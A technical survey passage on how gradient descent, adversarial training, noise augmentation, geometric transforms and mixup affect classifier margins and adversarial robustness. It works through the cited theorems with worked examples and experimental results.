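Sometimes the most robust solution is also the one that gradient flow favours. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analyse the smallest interesting case: a network with two neurons, one input and two training points, a negative one at −1 and a positive one at 1. The output is

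max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

The best threshold is 0, which gives a margin of 1. Gradient flow converges to this threshold once the average exponential loss falls below 0.5. Under the same condition, gradient descent with a small fixed step size also converges to 0, but for almost all starting points with loss below 0.5, the gap to the best margin shrinks exactly in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

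After each neuron has specialised on one of the two points, the threshold is at

(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero, while the denominator grows only like ln t. In 10,000 simulated runs with a common random initialisation, 2,368 trained successfully, and the numerator settled at 1 or more in about a tenth of those 2,368. In that tenth, getting within 0.01 of the best margin requires a denominator of about 100 or more, which takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

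Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow, but whether it is depends on how much margin one wants. If the numerator is 1 and the step size is 0.05, as in their simulations, the denominator exceeds 11 after a million steps, so the margin is above 0.9. Their explicit bound for early training is also mild. At a step size of 0.3, they prove a shortfall of only about 1% after a million steps. The result rules out reaching nearly the whole margin in reasonable time, but it matters little to someone who would accept 90%.

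### Whether noisy copies would help

The fragile network in the example from Vardi and colleagues still fits the training data after a good deal of random augmentation. If every training point gets 1,000 copies with spherical noise of length √d/4, the noise has length 13.9 for d = 3,072, about five times the length of the perturbation that fools the network. Random noise activates positive and negative neurons about equally, so their effects nearly cancel. The chance that the noise changes the network's label for a given copy is about 4 in a trillion, so the network almost certainly fits all three million copies. Adding just one copy of each point, displaced in the damaging direction, would rule this network out.

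That leaves open whether gradient training on the noisy copies would still produce a fragile network. The theorem of Frei and colleagues covers a very similar case. Their clusters consist of Gaussian noise around fixed centres, so the centres can be treated as true points and the training set as their noisy copies. The noise vectors can be as long as the centres, and for large d the theorem allows d² copies of each centre, or any other fixed power of d. If the number of clusters grows with d, gradient flow still ends at a network that a perturbation much shorter than √d can fool. This is compatible with the earlier guarantee for ε-respectful classifiers, because the convex hull of d² such copies contains a ball of radius only about √(2 ln d) around the centre.

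Changing the network can make it robust where noise does not. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied the same kind of clustered data but replaced the neurons' activation function with a polynomial version of the rectified linear unit. They show that gradient flow then reaches a network that generalises well and resists adversarial perturbations. So gradient descent can make augmentation unnecessary for nonlinear models too, but this has to be shown for each combination of architecture and data. For linear models, this is true on every separable data set, given a suitable loss and optimiser and enough steps.

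## Do adversarially chosen points need fewer additions than random ones?

Adversarial training, which adds points aimed at the current model's weaknesses, needs fewer additions than random augmentation if the learner takes gradient steps on them, but not if it may return any classifier that fits. If a linear learner may return any separator, its margin can stay below a fixed fraction of γ* for a number of rounds exponential in d, whereas polynomially many randomly perturbed copies are enough if the perturbations have the right length. A learner that takes a gradient step on each new adversarial batch reaches a good margin in a number of steps that does not depend on d.

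### Aiming at the current model

At each step, adversarial training finds, for each true point x with label y, the perturbation of length at most r that gives the current model the highest loss, then updates the model on the perturbed points. Because each batch depends on the current model, the augmentation adapts as training proceeds. Rajput and colleagues listed it as an open direction, and Charles and colleagues took it up for linear classifiers without the constant b, whose boundaries pass through the origin.

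For a linear model, the worst perturbation has a closed form. Suppose the loss is a decreasing function ℓ of the score y⟨w, x⟩. A perturbation δ changes the score by y⟨w, δ⟩, which is never less than −r‖w‖, and δ = −r·y·w/‖w‖ attains that value. Therefore

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(y⟨w, x + δ⟩) = ℓ(y⟨w, x⟩ − r‖w‖).

The worst copy of x moves a distance r directly towards the boundary, and crosses it if x is less than r away. It moves about √d times as far towards the boundary as a typical random copy at the same distance from x, or about 55 times as far for a 32 by 32 colour image (d = 3,072).

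The efficiency of adversarial points also limits how large r can be. If r is below γ*, the max-margin separator correctly classifies every adversarial copy, whichever model it was chosen against, with a margin of at least γ* − r. If r is above γ*, every separator mislabels the worst-case copy of at least one original point. Random noise can be several times longer than γ* before every separator mislabels some copy.

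### When the learner may return any separator

Charles and colleagues treat the general case as a game between two players. In each round, one player adds a copy of each true point, choosing the copy that is worst for the current separator. The other then returns any separator of all the true points and copies so far, trying to keep the separator's margin small.

To see what a round achieves, scale every w to length 1. The copy of x made against w₁ is x − r·y·w₁. A later separator w₂ fits that copy only if

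y⟨w₂, x⟩ ≥ r⟨w₂, w₁⟩.

If w₂ passes within ε of x, the left side is at most ε, so ⟨w₂, w₁⟩ is at most ε/r. A round therefore removes the small-margin separators that point in roughly the same direction as w₁ and leaves the others. In high dimensions very many others remain, because most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular.

The length of the game then depends on how many unit vectors can have pairwise inner products of at most ε/r. Such a set is called a spherical code. Its maximum size limits the number of small-margin rounds on every data set, and Charles and colleagues show that two true points are enough to make the game exponentially long:

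1. Put a positive point at γ*e and a negative one at −γ*e, where e is a unit vector.
2. Choose unit vectors v₁, …, v_m perpendicular to e, with all pairwise inner products below some number θ.
3. Let w_t = (ε/γ*)e + √(1 − ε²/γ*²)·v_t. Each w_t has length 1 and lies exactly ε from both true points.
4. Choose θ so that any two of the w_t have an inner product below ε/r. Each w_t then fits all the copies made against the others, and the learner can return them one by one for m rounds.

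The required θ is always more than ε/(γ* + ε), since r is below γ*. The resulting theorem lets the learner keep its margin at or below ε for

(1/2) · exp(c(d − 1)ε²/(γ* + ε)²)

rounds, where c is a constant whose value Charles and colleagues do not give. The cap bound used earlier for random noise supplies one. Two random directions in d − 1 dimensions have an inner product of at least θ with probability at most e^(−(d−1)θ²/2). Among m random directions there are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so some set of about e^((d−1)θ²/4) directions contains no bad pair, and c = 1/4 works. For d = 3,072, the learner can hold its margin at half of γ* for about 10³⁷ rounds. Allowing a constant b would only give it more separators to choose from.

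Forcing a margin above zero takes far fewer added points. Separators that touch a true point must have pairwise inner products of zero or less, and at most 2d unit vectors in d dimensions can satisfy that. The adversary therefore needs at most 2d rounds and adds at most 2d copies of each true point. Since 2d random copies surround a point half the time, choosing the copies adversarially saves almost nothing here. On the two-point data set, the learner can keep the margin at zero for 2(d − 1) rounds by using d − 1 mutually perpendicular directions, all perpendicular to e, and their opposites.

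For larger margins, random noise can need far fewer points, as the table further down shows.

### When each round is a gradient step

The learner in that proof switches every round to a separator almost perpendicular to all its earlier ones. A gradient method instead updates its current separator, so the number of added points needed is very different.

The clearest case is an adversarial version of the perceptron, one of the oldest learning algorithms. Scale the inputs so that ‖x‖ ≤ 1 and start from w = 0. At each step, pick a true point and compute its worst copy. If that copy has a score of zero or less, add y times the copy to w, and otherwise do nothing. Charles and colleagues bound the number of updates by following two quantities:

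- *Progress towards the best direction.* Let w* be the max-margin separator, scaled to length 1. Every copy has a score of at least γ* − r under w*, so each update raises ⟨w, w*⟩ by at least γ* − r.
- *Growth in length.* An update happens only when the copy's score under w is zero or less. It therefore raises ‖w‖² by at most the squared length of the copy, which is at most (1 + r)².

After T updates, T(γ* − r) ≤ ⟨w, w*⟩ ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ √T·(1 + r), and so

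T ≤ ((1 + r)/(γ* − r))².

The updates stop only when every worst copy is on the correct side, and at that point the margin is at least r. The bound on the number of updates does not depend on the dimension. If γ* = 0.01 and r = 0.005, at most 40,401 updates are needed to guarantee a margin of half γ*, while the ordinary perceptron needs up to 10,000 updates to find some separator. Including a constant b multiplies the adversarial bound by at most four, because the same proof works with an extra coordinate equal to 1.

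The bound also gives a way to choose r without knowing γ*. If a run has not stopped after ((1 + r)/r)² updates, γ* must be less than 2r. The doubling search used earlier for the noise length therefore also works for r, and its last successful run has a margin above γ*/4.

Charles and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, where each gradient step uses the worst copies of all n points. The average worst-case loss falls like ln²t/t, and once it is below (ln 2)/n, every worst copy must be on the right side, so the margin is at least r. They give the number of steps as roughly 1/(γ* − r)², but this leaves out other factors, including the step size, which their theorem requires to shrink in proportion to γ* − r when the gap is small. Including the step size makes the count closer to n/(γ* − r)³, which is still polynomial.

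Training on worst copies has an advantage over clean training because each copy is shifted against w, so every step also shrinks the part of w perpendicular to the best direction. Clean training leaves that part unchanged. In the earlier example that began with a w of length 10 perpendicular to the best direction, clean gradient descent needed about 900 million steps to reach a margin of 0.9. From the same start on the two-point data set with γ* = 1, training on worst copies with r = 0.9 and a step size of 1 passes that margin after 13 steps, by which time the perpendicular part has fallen from 10 to 2.6.

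Charles and colleagues ran experiments on two small data sets. For one, they drew 50 points from each of two circles of radius 1, centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and added (1, 0) and (−1, 0) so that γ* = 1. Training started from w = (0, 1), perpendicular to the best direction. The other contained measurements of two iris species, with γ* about 1.22. They compared r = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and tuned the step size separately for each. On both data sets, adversarial training reached a margin of r quickly and then slowed down, while clean training generally took much longer to reach that margin. Adversarial training also lowered the loss on the clean points faster than clean training, although it trained only on perturbed points.

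### Four ways of adding points to the same data

The table uses two 32 by 32 colour images with opposite labels, shifted and scaled to lie at distance 1 on either side of the origin, so γ* = 1. The target margin is 0.38γ*, the same margin guaranteed earlier with noise of length 8γ*.

| Added points | Learner | Radius r | Number for a margin of 0.38γ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Any separator | No limit | 3,073 points, which force the full γ* |
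| Spherical noise | Any separator | 8γ* | About 19 million points are enough |
| Spherical noise | Any separator | γ* | About 10⁹⁶ points |
| Adversarial | Any separator each round | Any r below γ* | More than 10²⁵ rounds of two points, in the worst case |
| Adversarial | Gradient descent from w = 0 | 0.38γ* | One step here; at most about 1,200 by the general theorem |

The guarantee in the last row, which looks far better than the others, covers only the learner that took the steps. Forcing a margin on an arbitrary separator takes at least d + 1 added points, and even 1,200 steps use only 2,400 copies. On this data set, a run from w = 0 places every copy on the line between the two images, so a different learner trained on those copies could still choose a boundary that almost touches both images.

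### Getting from r to γ*

Reaching a margin of r is fast, but increasing it from r to γ* is slow unless r is very close to γ*. Li and colleagues explain why for the exponential loss. Under worst-case perturbations, the best available margin is effectively γ* − r, and w grows roughly like ln t/(γ* − r). The component of w perpendicular to the max-margin direction stays bounded if the points nearest the boundary span the whole space. (The two-point data set fails this condition in any dimension above one.) The error in direction is therefore roughly proportional to (γ* − r)/ln t. Setting r = 0.9γ* makes this error about ten times smaller than in clean training, but it still shrinks only like 1/ln t.

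Li and colleagues prove an error of order 1/√T after T steps, up to logarithms, a much faster rate than the 1/log T for clean training. To get this rate, they fix T in advance and set r so that γ* − r is about 1/√T. For a million steps, even ignoring the factors for sample size and step size, r must be within about 0.004 of γ*, so the method requires knowing γ* almost exactly before training.

Their own test used four points in the plane, with γ* = 1 and r = 0.95. Over 25,000 steps, the adversarially trained classifier turned towards the best direction much faster than the one trained on clean data, and its weights also grew much faster.

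Changing the step size can also speed up this last stage. In *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) divide each step by the current loss, the speed-up already mentioned for clean training. Adversarial training then comes within order log n/T of the best robust margin, or log n/T² with a momentum-like acceleration. Clean training with the same kinds of steps is equally fast. The exponential advantage that Li and colleagues report is therefore over plain gradient descent, and a different step size can provide it without any added points.

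If r exceeds γ*, the worst-case loss has a single finite minimiser, as Li and colleagues show. On the two-point data set that minimiser is w = 0, which gives every input a score of zero. This is because even in the best direction the loss is e^((r−γ*)‖w‖), which grows with the length of w. More generally, w = 0 is the minimiser whenever r is at least the length of the average of yx over the training set. In the circles experiment that length is about 2, so an r between 1 and 2 would still produce a non-zero classifier, but its margin would be below r.

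### The norm of the perturbation decides which margin grows

So far the limit has been on the perturbation's Euclidean length. Attacks on images more often limit the change to each coordinate, which bounds the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm. The worst perturbation then moves every coordinate by r in the harmful direction, and the score falls by r‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For a general ℓq bound of r, the score falls by r‖w‖_p, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

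Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent on such copies tends towards the unit vector w that maximises

min over (x, y) in S of y⟨w, x⟩ − r‖w‖_p.

This is the ordinary Euclidean max-margin separator of a data set in which an ℓq ball of radius r replaces each true point. When q = 2, the subtracted term is r for every unit w, so the separator is the same as in clean training, but it can change with any other norm.

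*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) illustrates the difference with two positive points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and a boundary that must pass through the origin. Clean training tends towards w = (2, 1), which has a Euclidean margin of 0.56 and an ℓ∞ margin of 0.42. With ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.25, each point becomes a square, and the corner nearest the origin is (0.25, 0). Training then tends towards w = (1, 0), for which both margins are 0.50. The classifier becomes more robust to ℓ∞ perturbations and less robust to Euclidean ones.

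Feng and Paudice prove that for ℓ∞ perturbations with a fixed r, the error in direction after t steps is at most of order ln ln t/ln t for any constant step size. On the two points above, the error shrinks at that rate, and ln ln t/ln t is still about 0.19 after a million steps.

They also find that the dimension matters again under this norm. For any number of steps T above a certain minimum, they construct a single training point whose worst-case loss is still above a fixed constant after T steps, whatever the constant step size. The point has one large coordinate and 16T⁴ tiny ones. Each tiny coordinate is smaller than r, so the adversary can reverse its sign. This makes the weights on the tiny coordinates keep changing sign, and together they raise the worst-case loss by more than the large coordinate lowers it. The theorem rules out a dimension-free guarantee, but its smallest case has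 33 steps and about 19 million coordinates, so it implies little about images of ordinary size.

### What carries over to neural networks

For any classifier, if the worst perturbation within r leaves every training point with its correct label, the margin is at least r by definition. It is harder to find that perturbation and to show that training will produce a classifier that resists it.

The worst perturbation for a network has no closed form. Common methods approximate it by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, either in one step of size r or in many small steps that stay within distance r of the original point. These methods can miss the worst point, so a network that fits every perturbation they find may still have a margin smaller than r.

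The perceptron proof also fails for networks, because it requires a fixed vector w* that has a positive inner product with every update. In a network, the effect of a training point on the weights changes as the weights change, and such a vector need not exist.

The effect of adversarial training can be calculated exactly for the two-neuron network that Smorodinsky and colleagues analysed under clean training, with points at −1 and 1. Once the neurons have the right signs, the output never falls as x increases, so the worst perturbation moves each point a distance r towards the other. Adversarial training is then equivalent to clean training on −(1 − r) and 1 − r, and fitting those two points ensures a margin of at least r. With more inputs and neurons, the worst direction can differ from point to point and change at every step.

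Recent theory describes other differences between adversarial and clean training of networks, but does not yet give the number of steps needed for the margin. Feng and Paudice trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and tracked the sharpness of the loss, meaning its greatest curvature as the weights vary. In clean training, sharpness typically rose and then hovered near 2 divided by the step size. In adversarial training, it rose and then drifted downwards. When they replaced the adversarial perturbations with small random ones, sharpness behaved as in clean training, so the effect came from aiming the perturbations, not merely from changing the data at every step. But sharpness concerns changes in the weights, so a network with low sharpness can still have a boundary close to a training image.

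Li and colleagues tested whether the speed-up also occurs in networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell handwritten 2s from 9s. Adversarial training lowered the loss on clean training images faster than clean training did, and the difference was clearest in the narrowest network. They did not measure the margin.

Another experiment fits the linear picture less well. In a linear model, the points nearest the boundary determine the margin. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, identified the CIFAR-10 training images that an attack at a tenth of the usual radius could still flip. Shrinking the perturbations of these images to that tenth, or removing them, barely changed the network's final robustness, whereas doing the same to the remaining images reduced it substantially. A network can fail to achieve a margin of r at the images that are easiest to flip, however much it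 trains on them, and perturbed copies of those images then add little. The linear theorems rule this out by assuming that r is below γ*.

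## What do crops, flips, rotations and mixed images do to the margin?

Crops, flips and rotations usually don't guarantee a margin, because the copies they produce lie in too few directions to surround an image. They encourage a model to give an image and its transformed versions the same label, which is a different kind of robustness. Mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels, discourages the model's output from changing steeply between training images, but the output can still change steeply in other directions.

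### Long moves in few directions

The noise theorems assume displacements of a chosen length r in evenly spread directions. Geometric transformations satisfy neither condition. If a 32 by 32 colour image with values between 0 and 1 is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge by one pixel changes all three colour values of 32 pixels by 1, a displacement of √96, or about 9.8. If the columns alternate between black and white, a one-pixel sideways shift changes every value by 1, a displacement of √3,072, or about 55, which is the largest possible between two such images. By comparison, changing every value by 8 grey levels out of 255 is a displacement of only 1.7.

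Shifts and rotations are just as restricted in direction. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) describes each transformation with three numbers: a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and an angle. Its grid of 5 × 5 × 31 settings gives 775 versions of an image. A handwritten digit from the MNIST data set has 784 pixels and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so 775 copies are too few to surround either one. For two CIFAR-10 images with opposite labels, the whole grid adds at most 1,550 points, fewer than the d + 1 = 3,073 that any guarantee requires, so the worst-case margin stays at zero.

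A finer grid may not help. Flips, quarter turns and shifts that wrap around the edge only rearrange pixels, so they leave an image's total brightness unchanged. Suppose every positive image is brighter than every negative one, and x is the darkest positive image. A linear classifier that puts its brightness threshold exactly at x fits every such copy of every image, yet its boundary passes through x. (Shifts that fill the gap with black pixels can produce copies darker than x, which rule out this particular classifier.)

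### What a flipped copy does gain

In a two-pixel image, with brightness measured from mid-grey, a flip swaps the two coordinates. If the positive image is (2, 0) and the negative one is (−2, 0), their flips are (0, 2) and (0, −2). The vertical axis separates the two originals with the largest possible margin, 2, but both flipped images lie on it.

Once we add the flips, every separator must have the whole segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2) on its positive side, so the label cannot change between the image and its flip, a distance of 2.83. The label can still change right beside (2, 0) in another direction. The horizontal axis fits all four points and passes through both originals, so α = 0.

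A learner that maximises the margin gains more. The max-margin separator of the four points is the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, which gives an image and its flip the same score. The margin on the originals falls from 2 to 1.41, while the distance from the flipped images to the boundary rises from 0 to 1.41. In any separable data set that contains every rearranged copy of its images, the max-margin separator likewise gives an image and its copies the same score. Rearranging that separator in the same way gives another with the same margin. Only one separator has the maximum margin, so the two must be identical.

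This invariance can make the classes impossible for a linear classifier to separate. If we add all 1,024 wrap-around shifts of each 32 by 32 image, the max-margin separator must give equal weight to every pixel within a colour channel, so it can use only the average colour. If a positive and a negative image have the same average colour, no hyperplane strictly separates their shifted copies, because the convex hulls of the two sets of copies contain the same uniformly coloured image.

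### Random and worst-case rotations

Engstrom and colleagues tested image networks on rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. The table lists accuracy on unchanged test images, on randomly transformed images and on the worst combination of rotation and shift in the grid. "Worst of ten" training draws ten random transformations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

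| Data set | Training | Unchanged | Random | Worst on grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | Random transformations | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| MNIST | Worst of ten | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random transformations | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
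| ImageNet | Random transformations | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet | Worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, random augmentation made the network about as accurate on randomly transformed images as on unchanged ones. The network still misclassified about 41% of the images under at least one of the 775 transformation settings tried, because a modest error rate adds up over that many attempts. On ImageNet, random augmentation barely improved worst-case accuracy and lowered accuracy on unchanged images by ten percentage points.

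Standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet included random crops, which gave the networks some protection against shifts. Without the crops, worst-case accuracy under shifts alone fell from 66% to 46% on CIFAR-10 and from 60% to 45% on ImageNet.

Training against small pixel changes did not protect networks against rotations and shifts. Networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had only 1.2% accuracy on the MNIST grid, far below the standard network, and 6.0% on the CIFAR-10 grid. This is consistent with the fact that a small rotation can move an image much further in pixel space than the training perturbations do.

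The worst transformation is also hard to find by following gradients. Against the standard CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy only to 63%, while picking the worst of ten random transformations reduced it to 20%. Engstrom and colleagues think the gradient search does poorly because the loss has many poor local maxima as the shift and angle vary.

### When fitting the transformed data finds the right rule

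In *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) ask how many original examples a learner needs to be accurate on new natural data. They mostly assume that the transformations form a group, so undoing one or combining two gives another transformation in the set, as with rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. The orbit of an image is the set of all its transformed versions. In their model, augmentation means running empirical risk minimization on the full orbits of the training images.

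Augmentation helps if some classifier in the class correctly labels the natural images and all their transformed versions. Without augmentation, the number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With augmentation, it grows with the size of the largest such set that contains at most one input from each orbit (an image and all its transformed versions). For 100 images in four orientations, and a class that can label all 400 versions in every possible way, the largest set shrinks from 400 inputs to 100.

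Augmentation is still not optimal, because it enforces invariance only on the training images. The optimal learner also uses the fact that all transformed versions of a test image (its orbit) must have the same label. Shao and colleagues show that the difference in the number of examples the two approaches need can be arbitrarily large.

Augmentation can also do harm if no classifier in the class labels all the transformed images correctly. In one example, every natural photograph shows a land bird on land or a water bird on water, and the class contains two rules, one that labels the bird by its background and one that gives the opposite label. Ordinary ERM needs only one labelled photograph to pick the right rule. If augmentation adds a copy of each photograph with the other background, both rules are wrong on half of the enlarged data, so ERM may return either one.

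Rotations of up to 30 degrees do not form a group, since two rotations of 20 degrees make one of 40. Crops don't either, because they discard pixels. Some of the theory covers such transformations, but Shao and colleagues leave open how to state general guarantees for augmenting data with them.

### Augmentation as a choice of penalty

Random noise acts like a penalty on large weights, and other augmentations act like different penalties. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, work this out for linear models with squared loss. If the random copies of x average to x, and C is their covariance matrix, the average loss over the copies is

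(⟨w, x⟩ − y)² + wᵀCw.

For random noise, the second term is the ridge penalty. Random masking sets each pixel to zero with probability p and divides the others by 1 − p. Its penalty on each pixel's weight is p/(1 − p) times the squared weight times the pixel's average squared value.

A flip with probability one half needs a small adjustment, because the copies average to the midpoint between x and its flip Fx instead of to x. The penalty is then ¼(⟨w, x⟩ − ⟨w, Fx⟩)², which penalizes only the difference between the model's scores for an image and its flip.

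Lin and colleagues call the effect spectral regularisation. Training with augmentation is roughly equivalent to ridge regression on rescaled data, and the augmentation determines how much each direction is stretched. Masking and cutout, which blanks out a block of neighbouring pixels, tend to even out the variances across directions.

Masking can reduce the margin. Suppose each image has two pixels, with values 0.01y and y, where y is the label. Either pixel predicts the label perfectly, but the first requires a weight 100 times as large to produce the same score. The masking penalty is then the same for both pixels, because the first pixel's smaller values offset its larger weight. Training with masking therefore splits the score equally between them, so the weight vector w is proportional to (100, 1) and the margin is 0.02. Training with added noise instead makes w proportional to (0.01,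 1) and gives a margin of 1, the largest possible.

Lin and colleagues study test error, not margin. They find that common augmentations often increase the bias of a regression model with more features than examples, but do less harm in classification. They also describe work by Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) in which an augmentation that permutes parts of the input helps a two-layer convolutional network learn the essential feature.

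### Mixup

Mixup draws two training examples, (x, y) and (x′, y′), and a random weight λ between 0 and 1. It trains on

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)x′, with label ỹ = λy + (1 − λ)y′.

A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog thus counts as 70% cat. For simplicity, let λ be uniform.

With the logistic loss, the loss on a blend is λ times the loss for label y plus 1 − λ times the loss for label y′. Because the two examples are equally likely to come in either order, we can drop the second term and double the first without changing the average. Mixup is therefore equivalent to keeping each image's label and moving the image, on average, a third of the way towards a random training image.

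If we expand the loss for small moves, the second-order part includes a penalty proportional to the average of ⟨∇f(x), x′ − x⟩². This discourages steep changes of the output f in the directions that lead to other training images. Zhang, Deng and colleagues argued in 2021 that mixup in this way bounds some adversarial losses. For a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the mean of the data, we can derive such a bound without the expansion:

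1. The logistic loss is convex, so replacing x′ with the data mean can only lower the average loss. The mean has score zero, which leaves the blend with a score of λs, where s = y(⟨w, x⟩ + b).
2. The reweighted λ has mean 2/3. By convexity again, the average loss is at least the loss at a score of 2s/3.
3. If x is on the correct side at distance m from the boundary, then s = m‖w‖. A score of 2s/3 is exactly what remains after the worst perturbation of length m/3.

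The mixup loss is therefore at least as large as the adversarial loss with radius m/3. But this radius shrinks with the point's distance to the boundary, so a point very close to the boundary gets almost no protection. For example, take two points with opposite labels at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and let f(x) = x₁ + cx₂. Every blend has x₂ = 0, so the mixup loss is the same for every c, while the margin is 1/√(1 + c²), which is about 0.01 at c = 100.

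Mixup can also create labels that contradict the data. Suppose one positive point lies at 0 on a line, with three negative points at −1 and three more at 1. The nearest-neighbour classifier has a margin of 0.5. Under mixup, blends of negatives from opposite sides fall everywhere between −1 and 1, and close to 0 they outnumber blends with the positive point by nine to six. The average label there is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2. A sufficiently flexible learner that minimises the mixup loss therefore labels inputs next to 0 negative, which reduces the margin to zero.

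### Flat minima

Some recent theories try to cover many augmentations at once. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, start from the observation that a small change to a network's input has roughly the same effect on its output as some small change to its weights. If the loss is zero throughout a ball of radius ρ around each training input, it should also stay at zero under small changes to the weights. Such a solution is called a flat minimum. With probability at least 1 − δ, their bound is

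error on new data < loss on augmented data + ½Div + maxₖ √((vₖ ln(q/vₖ) + ln(M/δ))/q).

Div measures how much the new data's distribution differs from the original one, and q is the number of augmented samples. M regions cover the space of possible weights, and vₖ is the VC dimension of region k. A larger ρ reduces M, which tightens the bound.

The theory assumes that the augmentation has positive density everywhere in the ball, that the trained network has zero loss on the augmented distribution, and that the network behaves like its linear approximation. The first two assumptions alone imply a margin of at least ρ, whether or not the minimum is flat, because a continuous classifier with zero loss throughout the ball has no boundary inside it. They also presuppose the dense coverage that requires so many copies in high dimensions. Shifts and rotations cannot provide this coverage because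 they produce at most a three-dimensional surface through each image. The theory does not cover mixup because mixup changes the labels.

Yoo and Yoon measured how many augmented images lie close to the originals, but this measure does not show whether the augmented images surround the originals. AugMix and PixMix, two methods that blend images, produce close copies. On CIFAR-10, AugMix reduced the error rate under ℓ2 attacks from 78% to 71%, and PixMix reduced it to 65%. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, AugMix raised the error rate from 58% to 61%, and PixMix raised it to 64%. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the error rate was at least 98% for every method on every data set.

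### How much the model reveals about its data

Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, bound the expected gap between a model's loss on new natural data and its loss on the augmented training set. Let W be the trained model and E the N random transformations applied to each of the n training examples. The gap is at most

R · (√(2K) + √(2I(S; W)/n) + the average over examples of √(2Iᵢ(E; W)/N)).

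K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much augmentation changes the data distribution. The mutual information I(S; W) measures how much information the model contains about the training data, and Iᵢ(E; W) measures how much it contains about the transformations, given example i. The bound assumes that the loss rarely takes extreme values, and R quantifies this assumption. Any bounded loss satisfies it, with R equal to half the loss's range. None of the terms involves the distance to the decision boundary, so a model can have a small gap even if its margin is tiny.

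Flips show how loose the bound can be. K is zero if the data are symmetric under flips, but if flipped images never occur naturally, as with photographs of printed text, flipping half the images gives K = ln 2. For the 0/1 loss, R is ½, so the first term of the bound is 0.59 in this second case, however much data the learner has.

For a finite set G of transformations and a finite set of possible models, Bouyahia and colleagues simplify the last term to √(2 ln|G|/N). This appears to be a mistake. Together, N independent transformations can carry up to N·ln|G| of information, which cancels the N in the denominator, so the term need not shrink as copies are added. Replacing |G| with the number of possible models gives a valid term that shrinks as N grows.

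They also bound K using the average distance that the transformations move an input, provided the data distribution is smooth enough. If that distance is measured in pixel space, it can badly overstate the effect of a harmless shift, as the striped image shows. In their experiments with rotations and shifts of MNIST and FashionMNIST images, the estimated bound rose as the augmentation got stronger, mainly because K rose.

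## Does a margin on the training points protect new inputs?

A margin on the training points guarantees protection only for new inputs close to them. Suppose a classifier has margin m on the training points, and a new input lies at distance s from a training point with the same label. No perturbation shorter than m − s can make the classifier mislabel the new input. If s exceeds m, the training margin guarantees nothing for that input, and in high dimensions most new inputs are far from every training point.

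Adding more perturbed copies constrains the classifier around examples already collected, but protecting new inputs also requires enough true examples to show where the data lie. A proof may use a number of perturbed copies that is exponential in the dimension d, while the number of true examples, n, grows only in proportion to d.

### How little of the data's surroundings the training points cover

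Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, model each class as a smooth surface of dimension k in a space of much higher dimension d. Photographs of one object in varying light and from varying angles might form such a surface, since only a few quantities vary while each photograph has thousands of pixels. To resist every perturbation of length up to r, a classifier must be correct at every point within r of the surface, a region called a tube. A margin of r on the training points guarantees correctness only in balls of radius r around those points.

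If the surface has k-dimensional volume V and does not bend too sharply, the balls around n samples fill at most a share of about

(n·rᵏ/V) · (2π/(d − k))^(k/2)

of the tube. For a fixed n, this share tends to zero as d grows.

The reason is easiest to see for a flat two-dimensional surface and r = 1. A point at height s above the surface lies in a sample's ball only if the spot directly below it is within √(1 − s²) of the sample. In high dimensions, nearly all of the tube's volume is near its outer edge, where s is almost 1, so each ball covers only a small disc there. The disc's average area over the tube is 2π/d, compared with π on the surface itself.

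Khoury and Hadfield-Menell test on two parallel 20 by 20 squares, one for each class, a distance of 2 apart. A grid of 450 samples puts every point of the squares within distance 1 of a sample. But by their bound, the balls of radius 1 around the samples fill at most 3.5% of the tube of radius 1 around the squares in 100 dimensions, and at most 0.12% in 3,072 dimensions.

The volume share overstates the problem because it compares balls and a tube of the same radius. Suppose the balls have radius 1 but we want robustness only up to r = 0.5. Then it is enough for every point on the squares to have a sample within √(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.87, whatever d is. If we accept a robustness radius somewhat smaller than the training margin, the number of samples needed depends on k but not on d.

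### Two parallel planes

The dependence on k can still be severe. Suppose the two squares become k-dimensional cubes, still at a distance of 2, so that the best boundary runs halfway between them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider a learner whose classifier is correct throughout the ball of radius 1 around each training point but may return any label elsewhere.

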